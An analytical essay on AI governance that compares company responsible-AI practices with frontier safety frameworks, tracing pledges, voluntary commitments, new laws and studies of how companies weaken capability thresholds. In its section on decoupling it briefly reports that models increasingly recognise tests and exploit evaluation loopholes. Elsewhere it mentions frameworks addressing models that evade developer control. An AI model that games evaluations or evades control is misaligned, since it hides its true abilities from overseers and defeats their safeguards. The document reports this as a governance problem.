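# What responsible-AI governance teaches about frontier AI safety governance

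## What responsible-AI governance and frontier safety governance consist of

Responsible-AI governance is the set of principles, teams, reviews, impact assessments and documents that companies use to manage harms such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. Technology companies began building it around 2018 and, in several well-known cases, ignored, weakened or cut parts of it once those parts became costly. Frontier safety governance, which dates from 2023, is the set of frameworks, teams, evaluations and reports that developers of the most capable AI models use to manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Both are largely voluntary, so the record of responsible-AI governance may offer signs of how frontier safety governance will fare under pressure.

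### The older system

Responsible-AI governance grew out of public distrust. "AI ethics" and "responsible AI" refer to much the same work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) connects it to the "techlash", the turn against large technology companies that peaked around 2018 after episodes such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of Facebook users. Companies responded by publishing principles, hiring social scientists and having engineers write software that checks models for unfair results.

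An AI principle is a short public statement of a value that the company promises to respect. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) describes broad agreement across institutions and countries on fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and transparency. Principles don't tell an engineer what to do on a given day, so companies rely on policies and on a responsible-AI or ethics team, whose researchers, engineers and policy staff try to apply the principles to products. The team's tools include the impact assessment, a written study of whom a system could harm and what the company will do about it, and the model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its training, test results and limits. Many companies also run a release review, an internal check that a product must pass before launch. Reviewers may or may not have stop authority, the formal power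 to block or delay the launch.

Responsible-AI work in companies became more formal after its first years. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In the early studies, individual advocates did most of the work on their own initiative, and some developers discovered biases in their models by luck. Studies from 2023 onward describe dedicated jobs, regular procedures for fairness testing, and documentation duties that count toward some employees' performance targets. Training and organizational support still lag behind. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are good evidence of what employees experienced but poor evidence of whether the products did less harm.

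### The newer system

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The central document for governing them is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

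Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. The developer picks a danger, typically biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research, and describes how a model could cause severe harm. It then sets a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt, and tests its models for that ability with dangerous-capability evaluations. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has promised to apply the safeguards it named in advance, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If those safeguards are not ready, a pause commitment requires the developer to stop training or releasing models until they are.

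OpenAI's framework has two such levels. At the "High" level, the company must have safeguards before it releases a model. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model in cybersecurity can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

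The frameworks differ a good deal in what they commit companies to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. All twelve describe safeguards for release, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's are among those with conditions for halting a release but not for halting development.

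A risk threshold is different, although the two terms are often confused. In aviation or nuclear power, it is a stated maximum for the probability and severity of harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), frontier frameworks typically contain no explicit number of this kind. The British government used "risk threshold" for assessment results that should trigger action, and Meta uses it for degrees of help that a model gives an attacker. The phrase in a company document therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone has calculated a probability.

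Safety teams run the evaluations, build the safeguards and advise on releases. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group also approves the descriptions of how each danger could arise. Developers report the evaluation results in a system card, which resembles a model card but also covers safety tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the overall risk from a developer's models, including some that the company uses only internally.

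| Responsible-AI governance | Frontier safety governance | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles | Safety framework | A public promise about how the company will behave |
| Responsible-AI or ethics team | Safety team | Staff who look for harm and press for changes |
| Impact assessment | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Finding the danger before release |
| Model card | System card | Telling outsiders what the company found |

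Impact assessments and dangerous-capability evaluations correspond least closely. An impact assessment starts from the people a particular product will affect, while a dangerous-capability evaluation starts from the model and tests what it can do on its own or in anyone's hands. Principles and frameworks also differ in form, since a principle names a value, while the best frameworks specify an action and what triggers it.

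Companies do not always keep responsible-AI governance and frontier safety governance separate. Microsoft's frontier framework lets the company release low- or medium-risk models under the requirements of its existing responsible-AI program. NVIDIA counts unlawful discrimination at scale among its frontier risks and wants an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, to approve the assessments of its highest-risk models.

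### Timeline

- June 2018: Google publishes its AI principles, in the year from which Deng and colleagues date most technology companies' active work on responsible AI.
- 2022–2023: Meta, Twitter and Microsoft disband teams that worked on ethics or responsible AI.
- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
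- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit and so promise to publish frameworks. Four more join later.
- 2025: The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears, and California enacts Senate Bill 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- December 2025: Twelve companies have published frameworks, by METR's count.
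- February 2026: Anthropic sets itself dated safety goals, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives as the company completes or changes them.
- August 2026: OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports.
- September 2026: OpenAI rates its model Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, its first model at that level.
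- November 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken toward them.

### Decoupling

Critics of company AI ethics coined the term "ethics washing" for promises made to improve a reputation. Sociologists use an older and more exact term, "decoupling", for a gap between an organization's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the outcome the practice should produce.

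In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because the society around them regards such structures as rational and proper. Having them brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not they help with the work. When a structure gets in the way of the work, the organization has a reason to keep the structure but let its work diverge from it. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who introduces a formal policy to improve education but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

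Fairness testing is an AI example of the gap between policy and practice. Deng and colleagues found that companies in regulated fields such as finance, hiring and healthcare often formally require fairness testing but rarely assign people with the expertise to do it. The testing remains improvised despite the requirement. This is usually called symbolic compliance, in which a company meets a rule with visible procedures and paperwork that change little about what it builds or releases.

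Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this familiar gap between policy and practice hides a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. As outsiders demand more transparency, an organization that flouts its own policy looks dishonest, so organizations increasingly do what they promised. The remaining doubt is whether the promised activity achieves anything. Bromley and Powell expected the gap between means and ends to be most common where outcomes are hard to measure and where insiders champion a cause that began outside the organization. The problems they listed include increasingly complicated internal structures, permanent reform, and the diversion of resources from the organization's core goals.

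Testing before release shows how this could happen at a frontier company. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. A developer could therefore keep its promises, running every evaluation in its framework on schedule and with a competent team, and still release a model whose most dangerous ability the tests missed.

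The two gaps call for different repairs. More staff and real stop authority would do much to fix the fairness testing, but they would do little for an evaluation that a model can recognize, which needs a better design. Frontier safety also looks more exposed to the gap between means and ends than AI ethics was, because it aims to prevent a rare disaster. A company can measure whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men, but a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

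Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, object that the idea of a gap reduces the problem to poor implementation, low awareness or non-compliance. They argue that people in these companies often hold sincere ethical commitments, but that their profession, role and institution narrow some concerns and put off others. This seems right, and it fits Meyer and Rowan's sociological account, which doesn't require anyone to be a hypocrite. It is also a reason to spend less time on whether executives meant what they published and more on what their organizations reward, fund and permit. Loose policy also leaves room for individuals to act. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes employees who use their discretion over internal rules to pull practice back toward the stated values. An internal champion is an employee or executive who keeps a governance practice alive through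 personal effort and standing, without formal power.

### Testing a lesson by its cause

Arguments from an earlier technology to AI are common, and they usually rest on resemblance between the two. Vykhrest (2025), *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, is a thoughtful example. Vykhrest, who worked on platform safety at TikTok, applies five lessons from social media to AI, such as building safety in from the start and publishing test results, including failures. The essay concedes that social media amplified what users posted, whereas frontier systems generate, decide and act, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Vykhrest treats these differences mainly as reasons for urgency. They might equally be reasons to think that a particular lesson does not apply to AI, and resemblance alone cannot show which reading is right.

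Comparing the causes of failures is a stricter test. A company's decision to dissolve its ethics team in 2022 is, by itself, very little evidence about the future of a safety team in 2026. It becomes more informative once the reason is known, for instance that the team earned no revenue and its sponsor had left. It is then reasonable to expect a repeat if the same cause is present at frontier companies now and nothing new offsets it. If the cause is missing, the old failure is little evidence about the new team, however similar the two teams look on an organization chart.

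The 2018 principles were voluntary, so a company could rewrite or drop them with little legal consequence. Most safety frameworks also began as voluntary commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The frameworks it covers are therefore less voluntary than they were, though how much less depends on enforcement, and developers still write the text they must obey.

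Practices that survived need examining as well as those that failed. Smith and colleagues take from organizational research two conditions under which a company's practices come back into line with its stated commitments, a process sociologists call recoupling. The conditions are outside pressure, such as regulation, audits or public scrutiny, and commitment from senior management. Either works best when the company turns it into incentives for staff. One can look for both conditions at a frontier company.

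This method cannot isolate a single cause as an experiment would, because earlier failures usually had several causes and there are few companies to study. Evidence on frontier governance is also thin. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standardized external audits. Catastrophic risks differ in kind from bias or privacy loss, so some causes of the earlier failures could be stronger in frontier governance and others absent. The method produces expectations, some much firmer than others.

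The first five causes to examine are how easily companies can abandon a published promise, the vagueness that capability thresholds should remove, documents that staff can complete without changing the product, launch deadlines that leave less time for release reviews, and reliance on internal champions and on advisory teams that a reorganization can break up. The next five are leaders' beliefs about the risk, the commercial usefulness of safety research, how companies handle their own findings about harm, layoffs in a downturn, and whether companies have officers whose independence the law protects.

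## Published principles as a forecast for voluntary safety commitments

AI companies made public promises well before the safety commitments of 2023, and enough years have passed to see what happened to some of those promises.

### The wave of ethics guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, 88% of which appeared after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), the avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

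The documents agreed less than these counts suggest. Those that endorsed transparency disagreed about whether a company should disclose its source code, its use of data or the limits of its system, and about how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main proponents of audits, which let an outsider check the company. Companies mostly proposed technical solutions, which usually don't allow outside checks.

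Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, saw the convergence as a reason for worry. The shared principles resembled those of medical ethics, but medicine has four things that AI development lacks. First, doctors and patients share an aim, and doctors owe patients a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put another person's interests first, whereas AI developers owe theirs to shareholders. Second, medicine has a long professional history, with rules that the profession rewrote after scandals. Third, it has established ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics review committees. Fourth, licensing boards and courts can punish people who break the rules.

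Without these, Mittelstadt argued, a word like "fairness" hides disagreement, because people can sincerely hold incompatible ideas of it and each developer privately decides which one to use. Mittelstadt also expected reputational pressure to work only while the public was paying attention, and warned that voluntary declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading an ethics code changes engineers' decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer, and split them at random. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest learned that it was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM),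 a large professional society, and saw a short version of the code. All participants answered the same 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from programmers' posts online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". The groups did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

The study measured what people said they would do, and with groups of this size it could have missed a small effect. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the study found only that a detailed code had no detectable effect beyond that of a one-line statement. Earlier experiments on business codes gave mixed results. More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal said they would write software that cheats an inspection, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. That comparison was not randomized,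 so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Google's principles from 2018 to 2026

The experiment concerns individuals, but Google's AI principles are a good case for studying how a company treats its own promises, because the pressures that led Google to adopt and later change them are documented.

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees petitioned against it in April and dozens resigned in May. In June Google published seven principles and called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. Most were broad, for example that AI should be socially beneficial and avoid unfair bias. Google also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to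 cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It let the Maven contract lapse but said it would continue other military work, including in cybersecurity and training.

The next March Google set up an outside council of eight people to advise on difficult cases such as facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) described plans for four meetings that year and a public report. Time reported that within a week one member had declined the invitation and Google staff were petitioning against another. Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it. Since the dispute was about who sat on the council, the episode is poor evidence of how Google would have treated unwelcome advice. It does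 show how easily Google could end the council, which it had created with a blog post and closed with an editor's note at the top of the same post.

The list of forbidden applications lasted until February 2025, when Google's *Responsible AI* replaced the 2018 text with three tenets (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) that contain no pledge on weapons or surveillance. Google justified the change by saying that billions of people now use AI as a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks, and that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, with companies helping them support national security. In place of the bans, Google promised to weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law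 and human rights. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came just after President Trump took office and rescinded the previous administration's order on AI safety.

The same post announced an updated Frontier Safety Framework, with new recommendations for preventing model theft and a new section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. Google may well have been sincere both in withdrawing one voluntary promise and in extending another, but it made both decisions alone.

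In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The contract permits use for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web described its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as advisory, and reported that the government can ask for changes to the safety settings. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but this time management did not give way, according to Fortune (2026). In October Google DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in protest and described the decision to Biddle (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

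Google says the principles still apply. A spokesperson told the BBC that the company reviews such contracts for compliance with them, according to a Chinese-language report by 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, a researcher who fought the deal from inside, recalls DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, insisting that the principles "haven't changed". Some evidence suggests they still matter. In February 2026 Google dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. The review could evidently still lead Google to forgo a contract, at least for a purpose-built weapon, even without a published ban.

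### The forecast

Google's history suggests how a voluntary commitment is likely to develop:

1. A company under pressure publishes a pledge. The pledge earns goodwill, protest dies down and regulation looks less urgent.
2. Nobody outside the company can enforce the pledge, so it holds for as long as the company's leaders want it to.
3. Keeping the pledge becomes expensive, perhaps because of a lucrative contract or a competitor that made no such promise. By then the original pressure has often faded.
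4. The company rewrites the pledge, cites changed circumstances and pays a modest price in bad publicity and resignations.

This pattern comes mainly from one company, and it doesn't predict when a company will drop a pledge. Google's weapons pledge lasted more than six years, which is a long time in AI. Google had little reason to remove "Be socially beneficial" under pressure because it never kept the company from taking a contract, as the weapons pledge did. If that generalizes, precise promises are the most at risk, and the survival of a vague promise is very weak evidence that anyone is keeping it.

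### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and labeling AI-generated content, and were meant to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

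The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. The other ten companies ranged from 53.3% for IBM to 13.3% for Apple.

Differences between commitments were larger still. Labeling AI-generated audio and images scored 92.2%, although some companies earned full marks because they made no such models. Among the eight that did, the average was 83.9%. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws scored 34.4%. Protecting model weights scored 17%, with eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for weights, but that is arithmetically impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks, as it reports.)

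The companies mostly did what they had an incentive to do. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams the resources or authority to act.

Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, but only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights very well but kept its methods secret would score zero for that security. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The study is therefore stronger evidence that nobody could check the promises than that companies broke them. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments.

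The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because they required companies to publish a safety framework by the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep risk below the thresholds. METR noted in August 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit.

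Eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the promise by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The last signatories had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), so even they had had ten months.

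Unlike Google, these eight companies had no document to revise. They gained goodwill by signing, some at the summit and some later, but had not produced the document they promised. Still, twelve companies did publish one, including nearly all the best-known American developers, and nine of those had published nothing of the kind before Seoul. A voluntary commitment with a deadline and a visible product did change companies' behavior, at least in what they published.

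The closest match to the forecast came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. It cited a collective action problem, roughly that one developer's restraint achieves little if the others carry on.

### When a voluntary text becomes law

Governments later made some of these texts compulsory, which no one would have predicted from Google's history. At Seoul, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, said that regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Within two years, California, New York and the European Union had written safety frameworks into their rules, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

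| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed September 2025, in force January 1, 2026 | Signed December 2025, in force January 1, 2027 | Published July 2025 |
| Status | Binding on large frontier developers | Binding on large developers | Voluntary, but a recognized way to meet binding duties in the EU AI Act |
| Urgent incident reports | 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours for safety incidents | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
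| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | Fines under the AI Act |

SB 53 requires developers to describe in a framework how they assess dangerous capabilities and what they will do when a model passes a threshold. These capabilities are helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, conducting cyberattacks, and evading the developer's control. The RAISE Act has nearly identical text and requires developers to describe their evaluations "in detail". Both laws also require certain reports, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

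The EU Code is more specific about what a framework must contain. A developer must have its framework in place before putting a model on the market, and the framework must cover harmful manipulation as well as the dangers that SB 53 names. It must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when the developer's models might pass the highest one. Developers who do not sign the Code must show by other means that they meet the AI Act's requirements. The Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

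A million-dollar fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, so the American penalties probably work mainly by embarrassing the company and drawing the attention of a state attorney general. The EU fines are large enough to matter by themselves. As of December 2026, SB 53 has applied for eleven months and the RAISE Act has not taken effect, so it is too early to tell how strictly regulators will read a loosely worded framework. Congress could override the state laws, although Zhang and colleagues judge that the president generally cannot do so by executive order.

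SB 53 changes the forecast considerably on compliance, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks and lets an outsider enforce that requirement. It does much less to limit revision. A developer can replace its framework with a weaker one, as long as the new one still covers the required subjects. SB 53 had been in force for more than a month when Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, and it did not prevent the change. Weakening a framework is harder under the EU Code, which sets some of the content itself. A signatory that deleted its risk tiers would lose its simplest proof that it complies with the AI Act.

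Ethics guidelines also entered the law, but more slowly. One of the 84 documents in the survey by Jobin and colleagues was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of experts wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It came into force in 2024, and its preamble refers to those guidelines. This is evidence against Mittelstadt's warning that principles would substitute for regulation, though the warning fits better in the United States, which still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

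The guidelines took about five years to reach law, while the first safety framework came only two years before SB 53. The most likely reason is that European legislators had to devise duties from a list of values, while a framework already contained tests, thresholds and responses that a law could require. Zhang and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of such "if-then" commitments, who argued that voluntary frameworks could serve as prototypes for regulation. This seems to be roughly what happened.

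The two routes also differ in who writes the rules. In Europe, a publicly appointed group wrote the guidelines that fed into the law. Google wrote its 2018 principles itself, and they bound nobody by the time they became inconvenient. California and New York chose to enforce each developer's own document, which was quick and gives the public something definite to hold the developer to.

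## Whether capability thresholds make commitments harder to weaken

The thresholds in a developer's framework mostly determine how firmly anyone can hold the developer to it. In its 2018 principles, Google promised to avoid unfair bias, but nobody could say when Google broke that promise, because it came with no test and people disagree about what fairness requires. A capability threshold ties an observable event to an action. For example, if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before release. An outsider who learns that a model passed that threshold, and that the company released it without the safeguards, can identify the specific commitment the company broke.

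Developers make a similar case. Looking back on the first two and a half years of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the policy would be a "forcing function" that made safeguards a condition of training and launching models. It also hoped competitors would copy the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

Google's weapons pledge was also precise, but Google deleted it. A precise promise is embarrassing to break openly, so a company has a reason to rewrite it before breaking it. Capability thresholds might therefore fail mainly because companies revise them, and companies have now revised their frameworks often enough to check whether this happens.

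### Levels of ability and levels of risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of the thresholds are numerical. For example, a model reaches the Critical level in self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

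That number measures the speed of research. OpenAI has capability thresholds but no numerical limit on how likely severe harm may be before it must stop. This matters most when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because two people who accept every test result could still disagree about that. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version better organized than the old one but not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards leave out how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

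Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated maximum still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders can hardly examine such a limit. A published maximum also lets outsiders see when the company relaxes it.

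Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%, so immature science cannot explain the whole shortfall. The scores compare documents with an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice, and they measure whether a commitment exists, not whether the company keeps it. A low score is therefore weak evidence of dangerous conduct but decent evidence about accountability. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so nobody could show that a company had broken those commitments.

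### How often companies weaken their frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how frameworks change. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Seven developers had issued at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment was any statement binding the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.

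Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This includes 54 changes that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which count as weakenings under Zhu's rule. Excluding these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

The 75% figure leaves out the 173 commitments that the revisions added. With these included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. Neither figure shows whether frameworks got weaker overall, because deleting a pause commitment counts the same as lengthening the interval between reviews. The figures do show that companies loosened commitments despite having thresholds.

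Zhu's main question was whether a reader could learn of a change from the company's own account, such as a changelog or an announcement. Eight of the twelve pairs had such an account (the other four were all xAI's), and they contained 392 material changes. Zhu called a change "announced" if the account identified it and its direction, "partially announced" if the account named only the commitment or its general class, and "silent" if the account did not identify it even that far. There are two rates, depending on how one treats partial announcements:

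Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392 ≈ 64%

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakenings among changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
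| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a smaller or fine-tuned version of a model below the High level ordinarily needs no further safety measures. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions this. Microsoft said it was "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, but did not say that the interval would go from six months to twelve.

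Companies also disclosed weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. By the strict measure, companies did not identify 70% of weakenings, against 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the difference nearly disappears (33% against 30%), so companies often mentioned the topic of a weakened commitment without making clear that it had become weaker. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they have built.

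The breakdown by type modestly favors thresholds. Changes to triggers and thresholds had a lenient rate of 18%, the lowest of the nine types of commitment, compared with 36% for changes to internal governance. Zhu did not test these differences, and the groups are small. Still, companies would probably find it harder to change a threshold without mentioning it than to change a committee's duties.

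The method calls for some caution. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and the reliability checks also relied on Claude models, which Anthropic makes. Zhu, who wrote the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded independently. The models' codes agreed well on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but less on the line between announced and partially announced, where two checks fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. On a common sample of 50 commitments, those two checks gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for Zhu's codes. Counting framework sections instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49%. Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries' standards, so 64% could be high or ordinary.

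A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, solves most of the problem. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions. Zhu traced one of these redlines in full and found that it marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose accounts left two unidentified. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

### How a threshold loosens

The simplest way to loosen a threshold is to reword it. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had a level for models that could speed up AI research, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while the announcement described the definitions as sharpened. Zhu's side-by-side texts also show that the old level covered a model that "can or has been used" in this way, while the new one covers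 only a model that "has been used".

Without a figure or baseline years, DeepMind has more room to conclude that a given acceleration falls short of the threshold, even if, as it could argue, the "e.g." made the doubling only an illustration. xAI also removed a number. It had required a dishonesty rate below one in two on the MASK benchmark before releasing a system, but in June 2026 it replaced that requirement with a general statement about acceptable risk. Revisions can also strengthen commitments on balance. DeepMind's next one, in April 2026, strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six.

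A company can also gain discretion in how it measures a threshold without changing the threshold's wording. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for deeper tests. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgment on all the evidence. Some discretion is hard to avoid because the tests are imperfect proxies. Anthropic's models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

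Measurement rules can also weaken in small ways. Anthropic (2026) discloses several lapses from the first year of its policy. The company finished one round of evaluations three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and did not design the tests in one domain to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged the risk minimal, which seems fair for the three-day delay. But its remedies included lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six and making the policy more flexible.

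Companies also have a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself raised this problem. Crossing a higher threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive to find that its models fell below it.

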